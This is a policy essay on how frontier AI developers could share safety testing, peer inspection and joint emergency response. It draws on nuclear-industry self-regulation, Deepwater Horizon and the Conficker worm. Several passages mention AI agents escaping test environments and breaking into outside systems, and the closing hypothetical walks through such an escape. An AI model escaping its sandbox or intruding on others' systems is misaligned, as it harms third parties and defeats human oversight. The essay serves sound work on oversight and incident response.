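Separate agreements protect each company's secrets, but they can also prevent a tester from sharing what it learns from one company with the others. If CAISI discovers a weakness in OpenAI's model that Anthropic's model probably shares, it can't explain the details to Anthropic unless OpenAI gives permission or the agreement already allows it. Developers could all accept the same clause letting a tester describe a weakness to other developers without naming the company whose model has it. This would give them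 one of the main benefits of a common body without creating one.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can learn more than testers who see a model for a few weeks before launch, because they could read monitoring alerts, question engineers, and watch how a model behaves during training and internal use. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI who heard about the agents' message board in May 2026 could have asked the incident response leaders what they planned to do. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research arrived only after the attack.

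On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company when Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Nolan reported the decision that day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge, and neither company needed the other's consent to begin.

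Outsiders can't easily tell how far the companies have got. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary steps. Common Dreams reports Amodei's claim that the company had already taken many of the measures he was proposing for everyone, which included evaluators with "employee-like access". This suggests that Anthropic has made some progress, but it is the company's own account and does not establish how much an evaluator may see or publish. OpenAI is not known to have published how it has carried out its promise.

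An evaluator who depends on a developer for office space and access may gradually become reluctant to embarrass it. The evaluator's contract should therefore allow them to report a serious danger to someone outside the company without asking permission, and should prevent the company from ending their access because of a bad report. A common body could employ the evaluators and move them between developers every year or so. They would carry experience from one company to the next, so the rules on trade secrets would have to be strict. A developer that refused to share evaluators could still hire its own, but it would have more influence over them.

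### The case against one body

A body that tests every frontier model is an attractive target, because a spy who broke into its systems could learn about several companies' unreleased models at once. A mistake in its equipment could also affect all of those companies, much as Irregular's faulty scenario affected several in 2026. The body could limit these risks by testing models on the developers' own premises and never holding the weights. This would make accidents easier to contain, but it would also make the body less independent of the companies it tests.

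If all developers must pass the same tests, they will train their models with those tests in mind, and the tests may miss the same flaws in every model. Hassabis's proposal to keep tests secret and change them frequently is a fairly good answer to the first problem, because such tests are harder to prepare for. He also wants the body to encourage other auditors to develop their own tests, but this would help catch the missed flaws only if the auditors were free to look for dangers that the body had neglected. An authority that accredits auditors should therefore check their competence and independence, and let them choose many of their own methods.

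Most of the public criticism concerns control by the authority's founders. The companies that pay for the authority will help decide which models count as frontier models, who must submit to tests, and what result is a pass. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted by Kahn, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead regardless of the harm. Aidan Gomez expressed a similar worry when he called the big laboratories a "cartel".

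FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply with the rules. Kahn reports that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to look for misconduct, but a year with no restricted firms still looks lenient. FINRA has legal powers and a government supervisor, and an AI body with neither would probably find it harder to stand up to Google.

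Supporters can point to three safeguards in Hassabis's version that would help smaller companies. Independent experts would hold most board seats, models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the thresholds, and any organisation could join the group by building a sufficiently capable model. However, the three founders have not publicly committed to an independent majority.

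David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has responded very differently to proposals depending on who would enforce the rules. Kahn reports that in July Sacks thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. After Amodei's essay of 30 November, he attacked its plan for compulsory audits and evaluators as "regulatory capture", arguing that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models could not. His objection would be weaker if the rules exempted those models, as Hassabis proposes.

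The founders could also set the standard too low. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If the authority makes those practices the industry standard, a developer that passes every test could display its certificate and have less reason to improve. Outsiders could better judge whether the standard is too low if the authority published its pass marks and explained both the marks and every change to them.

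### How fast and how trusted could it be?

A common body could be quicker than a round of mutual tests, because it would have its staff, contracts and equipment ready before a model arrived. Hassabis's limit of 30 days seems realistic for a planned release. In an emergency, the body could help within days by running a focused test on every member's models, for example to check whether they share a newly discovered weakness. It would be too slow for the first hours, when the developer's own engineers have to stop the model. It would also have to set aside time for unusual tests, since a busy release schedule could easily take up all its staff's time.

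Developers should find it easier to show a model to a neutral tester than to a competitor, but they may be less willing to tell the same body about their failures. A developer would have reason to keep a near miss from an authority that might withhold its certificate, much as pilots were wary of the FAA. The planned authority would write incident-reporting rules and might also test models. If it also received the incident reports, a separate office should handle them, and the testing staff should not be able to search that office's records, with an exception for immediate danger.

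Responsibility for a release is clearest when the body only publishes its findings, since the developer then makes the decision itself. If the body issues certificates, Alder could blame it for passing a dangerous model, and the body could reply that it had tested only what Alder showed it. To prevent this, each certificate should state which version of the model the body tested, with which safeguards and for which dangers, and name the official who approved it. Alder should sign a separate statement that it has disclosed everything relevant and takes responsibility for the release. The certificate should lapse if Alder changes the model substantially after the test.

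## Has any industry policed itself while each firm kept control?

A common body without legal powers has to rely on its members to put pressure on one another. American nuclear utilities have done this since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each utility runs its own reactors and is responsible for them, but visiting inspectors grade every plant and the other chief executives are told the grade. INPO is probably the best example of an industry policing itself, although it has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can close plants. The chemical and offshore oil industries built looser programmes, and it is less clear that those worked.

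### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, wanted strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months after the commission's report, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Until then they had mostly kept to themselves, and officials told the scholar Joseph Rees that each had been an "island unto itself". After the accident they feared that the public would not tolerate another anywhere, so a careless operator in one state threatened the owners of every other reactor. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of the change, treats self-regulation as a surprising success.

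According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company with legal responsibility for running an American commercial reactor had been a member since INPO began. Members funded its $81.6 million budget that year, mostly through dues based on their number of plants and reactors. Its board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from the same utilities, so INPO was hardly independent of the industry. But it didn't lobby for nuclear power, because it believed that would damage its credibility.

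The best outside description of INPO is *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), in which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered it as a model for oil companies. INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of around 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their report. They watch operators at work and in a simulator, and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want staff to just tick boxes.

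Each plant then gets a rating from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Share of plants around 2010 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulates the plant in front of the industry |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | The plant works on the weaknesses in its report |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | INPO follows the repairs more closely, and for a 4 the chief executive must explain the result to the others |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant has serious problems and should shut down |

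The explanations take place at a yearly conference, where INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's rating. The executives may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. INPO shares general lessons with all members on a private website without naming the plant. Members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits.

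Utilities insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reads INPO's ratings at INPO's office and charges highly rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and even then would probably lose its cover. If a member ignores INPO's advice, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

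The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up the industry's self-policing. It licenses reactors, does its own inspections and can close a plant. INPO keeps individual reports private, but the National Commission found that INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

American nuclear plants improved greatly under this system. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. INPO also reports that workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level. INPO wasn't the only cause, since the NRC was regulating the same plants and owners earn more from reactors that run reliably.

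### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest known dispute with a member concerned Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. The record is unusually full because Austin (1988), an executive at the company, sent the NRC a long letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, had set out what happened:

- December 1984: Inspectors found that performance was declining, and INPO told the company's two top executives.
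- December 1985: INPO inspected again, earlier than normal. Pate called the plant's standards "unacceptably low", and INPO gave it a 5.
- January to May 1986: The executives were defensive. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a small team to check progress.
- October 1986: INPO inspected early once more and raised the rating to 4.
- 31 March 1987: The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.
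- April 1987: At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery.
- August 1987: The company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan left its basic approach to running reactors unchanged.
- September 1987: The company told the NRC's commissioners that the problems lay mainly at the plant and not at headquarters. They didn't accept this. INPO inspected the plant and gave it another 5.
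- December 1987: The company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, then gave way after Pate insisted. Witnesses had described operators playing video games, holding rubber-band fights and, on one occasion, all being asleep in the control room.
- 11 January 1988: Pate asked the company to send his findings to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

Austin forwarded the letter 18 days later and said senior management accepted full responsibility. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, according to the National Commission. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, refused to authorise a restart until the agency was satisfied the public was safe. The agency also decided to fine the company and some of its employees, as a letter from the NRC (1988) to a Pennsylvania official confirms.

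INPO noticed the decline at Peach Bottom 27 months before the shutdown, which is a success for peer inspection. But the plant kept running for more than a year after INPO gave it the worst possible rating. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to close the plant, but Pate's account suggests that the NRC acted on reports from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act on what they told them. The NRC had also criticised Peach Bottom's management in June 1986 and let the plant keep running.

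INPO was more effective after the shutdown. The company needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it could not dismiss other utilities' criticism as easily as before. INPO could also take its case to the company's board and its insurer. Of the five steps of decision authority, INPO's were holding information, judging it and recommending action. It never took over the plant, and without the NRC it might have kept making recommendations for years.

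### Davis-Besse

INPO's system failed at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away the metal. The hole was about six inches deep and reached a thin stainless-steel lining, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called the incident the most serious safety issue in the American commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

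NRC inspectors found that the corrosion was evident by 1998 at the latest. On its normal schedule, INPO would have inspected the plant about twice between then and the discovery. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its teams missed the warning signs or saw some and failed to press the owner, FirstEnergy.

Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because the NRC publishes its assessments and did no better. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) points out that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC reported how badly the corrosion had damaged safety and announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top-performing plants. The industry and the NRC had both misjudged this kind of corrosion in 1993, when they agreed that workers would probably notice a leak before it did much damage, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse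 Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

Inspectors from other utilities are good at noticing when a plant falls below the industry's usual standard, as Peach Bottom did, but they are less likely to question something the whole industry believes. At Davis-Besse, wider publication might have let an outside metallurgist challenge the assumption. This is another reason for AI developers to include outside testers, who should see the evidence as well as the conclusions.

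INPO did learn from the failure. It asked every American plant to discuss the case with its managers and to investigate any unexplained readings. In 2003 it began special visits to look for boric acid corrosion, and in 2004 the industry wrote down what it meant by a strong safety culture. The public had less opportunity to learn because INPO's report on Davis-Besse, which found that the owner had put production ahead of safety, was confidential until somebody leaked it in November 2002, as Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported.

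### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association adopted it a few years later. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness, but until 2002 the programme didn't require outside certification, and companies that broke their promises faced few consequences.

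King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promises made a difference by comparing members with non-members in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for each plant's size and product type. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

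Later research on accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 was more favourable. Using a method meant to account for the possibility that safer companies were more likely to join, it found that membership appeared to prevent about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Both results could be right, because an explosion wrecks the owner's own plant, which gives a manager good reason to follow advice on preventing one, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary AI body might similarly do well at stopping agents from damaging a developer's own systems but badly at protecting people outside the company.

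Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. That is a good reason for companies to start such a programme, but it also means the programme could satisfy its founders without satisfying the public. The association had invited people to "track us", so in 1998 campaigners telephoned 187 members' plants with seven basic questions. PIRG (1998) reported that at 72 plants, callers couldn't reach anyone who would answer. The test was crude and run by critics, but a plant needed only to answer a few simple questions to pass.

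### The offshore oil industry

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill. The commission President Obama appointed to investigate wanted oil companies to set up a safety institute like INPO. The institute's staff and experts on loan would inspect every member's operations and compare them with the best practice in the world. Companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling in federal waters.

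The National Commission insisted that this institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. In 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The centre does useful work promoting safety audits and spreading lessons among its members, but when a public rule would be safer and more expensive, API may be lobbying against it. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations Requires Collective* (2016) was still urging the industry to create the independent body that the National Commission had recommended.

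Oil companies had reasons to hesitate. They drill in many kinds of places with changing technology, while nuclear plants stay in one place and use few designs. An inspector on loan from a competitor might also learn valuable secrets. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the National Commission that "safety is not proprietary", but he appeared to doubt that every part of INPO's model would suit oil drilling. AI developers resemble oil companies more than nuclear utilities in both respects. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could at least avoid API's conflict of interest by not lobbying.

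### Would it work for AI developers?

Several writers have proposed borrowing from the nuclear industry. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied nuclear power and aviation and concluded that voluntary safety bodies can be important for frontier AI because they draw on the companies' own expertise. RAND, a research organisation, lists an industry consortium that certifies its members as one of four possible ways to enforce AI security standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would rely much less on industry. It wants the government to examine every large developer from the outset and to be the only body that imposes binding penalties. Accredited private inspectors could supplement government examiners but not replace them.

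Peach Bottom gives some support to both sides, since INPO identified the problems early but only the NRC could shut down the reactors. Whether combining an industry body with a regulator would work for AI depends on whether developers have the same reasons to cooperate as the utilities had.

**Shared fate.** AI developers suffer from one another's failures, but they can also profit from them. In the 1980s most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so when the Peach Bottom nuclear plant shut down, a utility in Georgia couldn't take its customers. By contrast, when the American government froze Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI within minutes. Members of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, kept sharing safety information after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, so sharing can survive some rivalry. But they had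 already spent years building trust, and none of them was trying to invent a better reactor before the others.

American law also gave reactor owners a direct stake in one another's safety. The Price-Anderson Act requires each owner to help pay for an accident at any plant once the damage exceeds that plant's private insurance. Reddy, who writes about insurance and liability for AI, argues that this gave operators a strong incentive to monitor their peers. AI developers have no such arrangement, so an accident at Meta costs Google money only if customers, investors or politicians blame the whole industry.

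**A credible regulator.** No American agency can routinely inspect frontier developers and shut down unsafe operations, as the NRC can with nuclear plants. The government can freeze a model through export controls, but developers can't easily predict when it will do so, or avoid it by following known rules. The National Commission describes what can happen when a regulator leaves companies to police themselves. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks including Bear Stearns had badly misjudged mortgage securities, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

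Regulating AI the way governments regulate nuclear power would be difficult but not absurd. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that training a frontier model takes scarce and expensive hardware, and that many of the steps in making this hardware can be done by only one to three companies in the world. A government could therefore find out who is training large models. That would help it decide whom to inspect, but knowing where the chips are wouldn't reveal whether a company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

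Developers could penalize poor safety ratings financially by starting a joint insurer that charges lower premiums to those with good ratings. But there are so few developers that each would bear a large share of any loss. If 26 utilities share a $1 billion loss equally, each pays about $38 million; if six developers do, each pays about $167 million. With that much at stake, they would watch one another closely, but a careful developer might refuse to join a pool with a reckless one. A utility has little choice about joining because it would struggle to operate without insurance, whereas a rich developer could pay for its own accidents. Large customers could apply some of the same pressure by asking to see a supplier's rating before signing a contract, but the rating would soon stop being secret.

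A private meeting can put useful peer pressure on chief executives if they care about one another's opinion and keep quiet afterwards. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg would probably care, but it is harder to imagine all three keeping a competitor's bad score to themselves shortly before a share sale. INPO publicly praises only the best performers, but if an AI body praised four developers out of six, everyone would know which two had done badly. It could instead give each company its own score and reveal only the average, but that would remove most of the embarrassment that makes INPO's meeting useful.

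Even the nuclear industry may be losing some of this cohesion. INPO's members have long been established utilities, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join. INPO evidently knows it has to win them over. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Nuclear News, 2026), it set out to explain how its focus on safety helps both utilities and newcomers to grow. AI has far more newcomers, some in China or publishing their models' weights, and no insurer or licensing agency pushes them towards a common body.

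Copying INPO in full is therefore unlikely to work for AI without a regulator and some financial penalty, but developers could adopt its inspections without waiting for either. INPO's teams spend much of their time studying how people run a plant. AI evaluators mostly test models, so they could miss the kind of mistake that OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June, when they traced an alert to its source and let the test continue. Visiting engineers could watch a practice emergency, read a sample of old alerts and ask who has the authority to stop a run. They could do most of this without seeing how the next model works. They would need to visit more often than every two years, since a developer may replace its models and tools several times in that time.

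Developers could also agree in advance on what happens when a member ignores the inspectors, with much shorter delays than INPO's. Suppose the inspectors find that the hypothetical developer Cedar leaves its agents running overnight with nobody watching the alarms. They tell Cedar's chief executive the same day. If Cedar hasn't fixed the problem within a week, they tell its board and the other chief executives, and after two weeks they tell its insurer and the government. If an agent has already entered an outsider's system, they skip the waiting periods. Cedar would still run its own systems, but its board would hear of the danger within about a week. In Pate's account of Peach Bottom, INPO first briefed a board committee 32 months after warning the chief executive.

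## How can several organisations run one emergency response together?

Once a model's agents get into other people's systems, several organisations may have to act within hours. The developer can stop the model, a cloud provider can cut off its traffic, and the victims have to clean their own machines. American emergency services have a similar problem when a wildfire burns across land that several agencies protect. They use unified command, in which the agencies' leaders direct one response together.

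### How unified command works

In the early 1970s, American agencies that fought wildfires together used different terms for the same things, had incompatible communications, and weren't always sure who was in charge. Firefighters in California developed a common system to fix this. It grew into the National Incident Management System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published in 2004 and revised in 2008 and 2017, according to its *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*. The system is meant for everything from traffic accidents to major disasters. American federal departments still have to use it, according to the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01*.

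In an ordinary incident, one commander sets the objectives, and the chiefs of operations, planning, logistics and finance report to that commander. If several organisations share responsibility for an incident, a small group of leaders replaces the single commander and the rest of the structure stays the same. Under the rules in FEMA's *Unified Command*, each partner keeps authority, responsibility and accountability for its own staff and resources.

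The fullest guide is the National Response Team's *Unified Command Technical Assistance Document* (2007), written by 16 federal agencies that plan for oil and chemical spills. Under its rules, a response goes roughly like this:

1. The leaders hold a short private meeting. Each explains what its organisation can contribute and what limits it, including any political limits.
2. They agree on priorities and one set of objectives, each with a deadline and a way to tell whether responders have met it.
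3. A planning chief turns the objectives into a single action plan, and the leaders approve it. Each plan usually covers 12 or 24 hours.
4. One operations chief directs the work. This person normally comes from the organisation with the greatest legal responsibility for the incident.
5. The leaders choose a spokesperson. After the meeting they speak with one voice.
6. They repeat the process for the next period.

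The leaders share buildings where they can, which saves money and reduces misunderstandings. Each responder has only one boss, and a supervisor ideally has about five subordinates, according to training material from the U.S. Fire Administration. A county firefighter may therefore take directions from a state operations chief. The county keeps its authority because its own leader approved the plan and can refuse to approve the next one.

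To join the command, an organisation should be responsible for part of the incident and have resources to contribute. It must also have someone available day and night who can commit its staff and money without first calling headquarters. Organisations that don't qualify can raise concerns through a liaison officer. The command should be as small as possible, and its members' staff need to work together too. An earlier guide, the National Response Team's *ICS/UC Technical Assistance Document*, warns that in exercises and real incidents, leaders sat together while their staff still worked apart.

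When the leaders disagree, they first try to talk through the underlying issue. If that fails, they normally defer to the member with primary jurisdiction over it, so the police would probably decide whether to close a road. In a spill, they can also ask a regional team of government agencies for help. If they still can't give responders clear objectives for the next period, the National Response Team considers the command to have failed.

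Oil spill responses have a further safeguard. A federal official, the on-scene coordinator, can always direct the response, and must do so if the spill seriously threatens public health or the environment. The company that caused the spill can argue with the government inside the command, but it can't veto the government's orders.

### Deepwater Horizon

This arrangement had its hardest test after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. BP, which was responsible for the leaking well, sat in the command with federal and state officials. BP was legally required to pay for the clean-up, and the government needed its help because the wellhead was about 1,500 metres underwater and the oil industry had most of the equipment and engineers needed to work at that depth.

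The federal government had the final say in the oil spill response. Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen became National Incident Commander. He reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security and oversaw the federal command, which coordinated offices in the affected states, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Policy Brief*. Many state and local officials were used to disasters in which a state leads and the federal government helps. Few people outside the spill-response community knew that the rules for oil spills were different, and this delayed cooperation between federal, state and local responders.

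The command's biggest failure was in measuring the leak. From late April to late May, the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day. In August, government scientists estimated that about 4.9 million barrels, give or take about 10%, had escaped before BP capped the well on 15 July, according to the safety trade magazine ISHN. That averages roughly 56,000 barrels a day, 11 times the earlier estimate.

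BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the spill. American law allowed a fine of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the company had been grossly negligent. At the lower rate, 87 days at 5,000 barrels a day would have meant a fine of up to about $480 million. The August estimate was that about 4.1 million barrels had reached the sea, not counting the oil BP captured, which would mean a fine of up to $4.5 billion at the same rate. The National Commission saw this as a particular reason for the government to use its own or independent scientists, according to Facing South's *Oil spill commission hits feds on flow rate, dispersant, how much oil* (2010).

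The low estimate may also have hampered efforts to stop the leak. In May BP lowered a steel dome over the largest leak, but crystals of gas and water clogged it and made it float. The commission's staff thought that the lack of an accurate flow rate might have hindered planning for the dome, though they weren't sure that BP would have done anything differently with a better figure. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) adds that the error may have caused BP's next attempt, pumping heavy drilling mud into the well, to fail.

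The government, as well as BP, contributed to the problem. Government scientists wanted to publish their worst-case estimates in late April or early May, but the White House budget office refused, according to the commission's account in PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010). A rule that everyone speak with one voice can prevent confusion about which beaches are closed. But the rule is dangerous when the responding organisations don't know the answer, because the public hears a single confident figure and doesn't learn that some experts disagree. The oceanographer Ian MacDonald told a hearing that understanding of the leak "consistently lagged behind events" (MacDonald (2010), in *Determining the Rate of the BP Oil Discharge*).

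The government eventually did both jobs without BP. Allen assigned the measurement to a group of scientists led by Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey. She was to produce a quick first estimate and then a final one using several peer-reviewed methods, according to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies*. BP and government officials had been briefing reporters together, but Allen did so alone from the beginning of June.

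In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress, and admitted that one of its executives had withheld documents and given false information about the oil flow. He had been BP's deputy incident commander in the unified command. A judge dismissed the obstruction charge against him, and a jury acquitted him of lying to investigators.

The commission credited Allen and the Environmental Protection Agency's head, Lisa Jackson, with making reasonable decisions in difficult circumstances, but found that the government had no excuse for being unprepared to use chemicals that break up oil. It also wanted the government to develop its own expertise in stopping an undersea leak. Without that expertise, an official with the legal right to overrule the company may not know when to do so.

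### The Conficker Working Group

The internet companies that fought the Conficker worm had no official who could overrule any of them. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, most of which lacked a recent Microsoft update. Every day, each infected computer tried to contact 250 web addresses that the worm generated with a formula. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to send new commands to the whole network. Once researchers had worked out the formula, defenders could register the addresses first.

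At the end of January 2009, Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran addresses ending in .biz, for help against the Conficker worm. Neustar's Rodney Joffe persuaded ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses worldwide, to waive its registration fees. Antivirus companies, researchers and other address registries joined them, and the core members met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. By the time they announced the group on 12 February, they had registered every address that Conficker would try for the next ten days.

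The worm's author responded with a version that would produce 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under 116 domain endings, many of them national. The group had less than three weeks to bring in registries from more than 100 countries. Some registries wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening the registry. But nearly all cooperated, including China's, which the group had expected to be difficult, and on 1 April the defenders blocked every address.

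Most of what outsiders know about the group comes from *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review by the consultancy The Rendon Group that the Department of Homeland Security paid for. The consultancy interviewed 15 members, and members also checked the draft and helped write the recommendations. Their involvement could have made the review too favourable, though several members insisted that it shouldn't play down their failures.

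Members regarded keeping the author from controlling the network as their biggest success. They certainly made it harder to control, but nobody knows what the author planned to do with it, so nobody can say whether they prevented a major attack. In March they failed to register two or three addresses (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), which helped the author to upgrade nearly a million computers. A week after 1 April, the author sent out another version through direct connections between infected machines, which blocking addresses could not stop. At least five million computers remained infected, and some members called the cleanup an "absolute failure". Nobody had identified the author by the time of the review.

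Many of the weaknesses came from relying on volunteers with other jobs. One member described the group as a "coalition of the willing", because anyone who received an unwelcome order could quit. By late March its main mailing list had at least 300 people, too many for quick decisions. About a dozen people therefore managed the group, while separate teams dealt with analysis, address registration, data, repairs and the press. This helped, but the teams didn't always tell one another what they were doing.

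Competition among members was easier to manage than publicity. Companies could have used data about infected computers to sell clean-up services, so the group stored the data at Georgia Tech, a neutral university, under agreements about access. Microsoft asked members to wait for a joint announcement, but some spoke to reporters anyway, and other members thought these people were trying to take credit for everyone's work.

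Members recommended that the next group agree early on its goals and on how to make decisions, set rules for sharing and publishing data, and hire two or three people to track daily tasks. They also wanted a formal way to alert the government. Its cyber emergency team had joined the mailing list only in mid-March, although some members had recognised the threat as early as December. Most of all, members wished they had prepared for a long fight. One member thought another malicious program, Zeus, had grown so big because everyone was busy with Conficker.

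AI developers could copy much of this, but Conficker was an easier case in that the worm's author was outside the group, so no member had to investigate itself. No public body supervised the group when it acted on other people's property. Registries sometimes took down a legitimate website by mistake and restored it when its owner complained. Mistakenly shutting down an AI service that a hospital was using might do more harm before anyone could reverse it.

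### An invented AI emergency

The following hypothetical response uses the American rules and the lessons from both cases. Alder, Birch and Cedar, the developers from earlier examples, all test models in an environment supplied by a contractor, Hazel. Alder rents its servers from a cloud provider, Elm. The five companies have agreed in advance on contact numbers, confidentiality rules and who may start a joint response.

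#### The first hour

At 2:00 on a Saturday morning, Elm notices that Alder's test servers are logging in to the systems of a payroll company.

- 2:10: Elm telephones Alder's duty engineer.
- 2:20: Alder's engineer stops the test, cancels every password that Alder had given its agents and preserves the logs. The engineer needs nobody's permission.
- 2:35: Traffic is still leaving one server, perhaps from a program that an agent left running. Elm blocks it, as its contract with Alder allows.
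- 2:45: Alder sends Birch, Cedar and Hazel three facts: agents have reached the internet, they were using Hazel's environment, and nobody yet knows how they got out. Birch and Cedar each decide to pause their own tests in that environment.
- 2:55: Alder calls the payroll company and tells it which accounts the agents used.

#### The first day

The leaders meet by video at 3:30. Alder, Elm and Hazel join because each controls part of the problem, and Birch and Cedar join because their models may have escaped in the same way. The payroll company can join while its systems are in danger. Government cybersecurity officials send a liaison officer and keep their existing legal powers.

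Alder supplies the operations chief, since its engineers know the agents best. An outside team of investigators counts the damage, using Elm's traffic records as well as Alder's logs, because Alder has an interest in a low number, just as BP did. Birch and Cedar don't take part in the count either, as they might win Alder's customers if the number is high. Elm may not be neutral, even though it is a cloud provider. Real cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in developers whose models they host, and Google also competes with those developers.

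Their first plan runs from 4:00 in the morning to 4:00 in the afternoon.

| Objective | Who does the work | How the others know it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Stop any program that the agents left on outside systems | Alder finds it, and the owner of each system removes it | Elm and the system's owner see no further activity |
| Speak to every known victim | Alder | The investigators compare the calls with their own list |
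| Find out whether other models escaped | Birch and Cedar search their own records | Each answers yes, no or not yet known |
| Close the route to the internet | Hazel | An engineer from Cedar tries to get out |
| Preserve the evidence | All five companies | The investigators check that the logs are complete |

At noon the command's spokesperson, who doesn't work for any of the three developers, makes a short statement naming Alder, giving the lowest and highest plausible numbers of affected organisations, and explaining how others can check their systems. If the investigators and Alder disagree about the number, the spokesperson gives both figures. The members all give the public the same advice about what to do. Alder apologises in its own name and answers questions about its own decisions.

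#### The first week

On Sunday, Birch finds that one of its models had reached two real companies in May. Birch informs the companies itself, and its engineers join the repair work. Cedar finds nothing and leaves the command on Monday, but stays on the warning list. By Tuesday, the investigators have raised the number of affected organisations from three to eleven, and the spokesperson publishes the change with an explanation.

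Alder wants to resume its hacking tests on Wednesday. Hazel has repaired the environment, but the investigators still don't know why the agents started attacking outsiders, and Birch objects. If the members follow the American rule on disagreements, they defer to whoever has primary responsibility for the matter, which is Alder, the company that caused the incident.

| Action | Who can take it | What the other members can do |
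|---|---|---|
| Stop the model or change its permissions | Alder | Supply evidence and ask |
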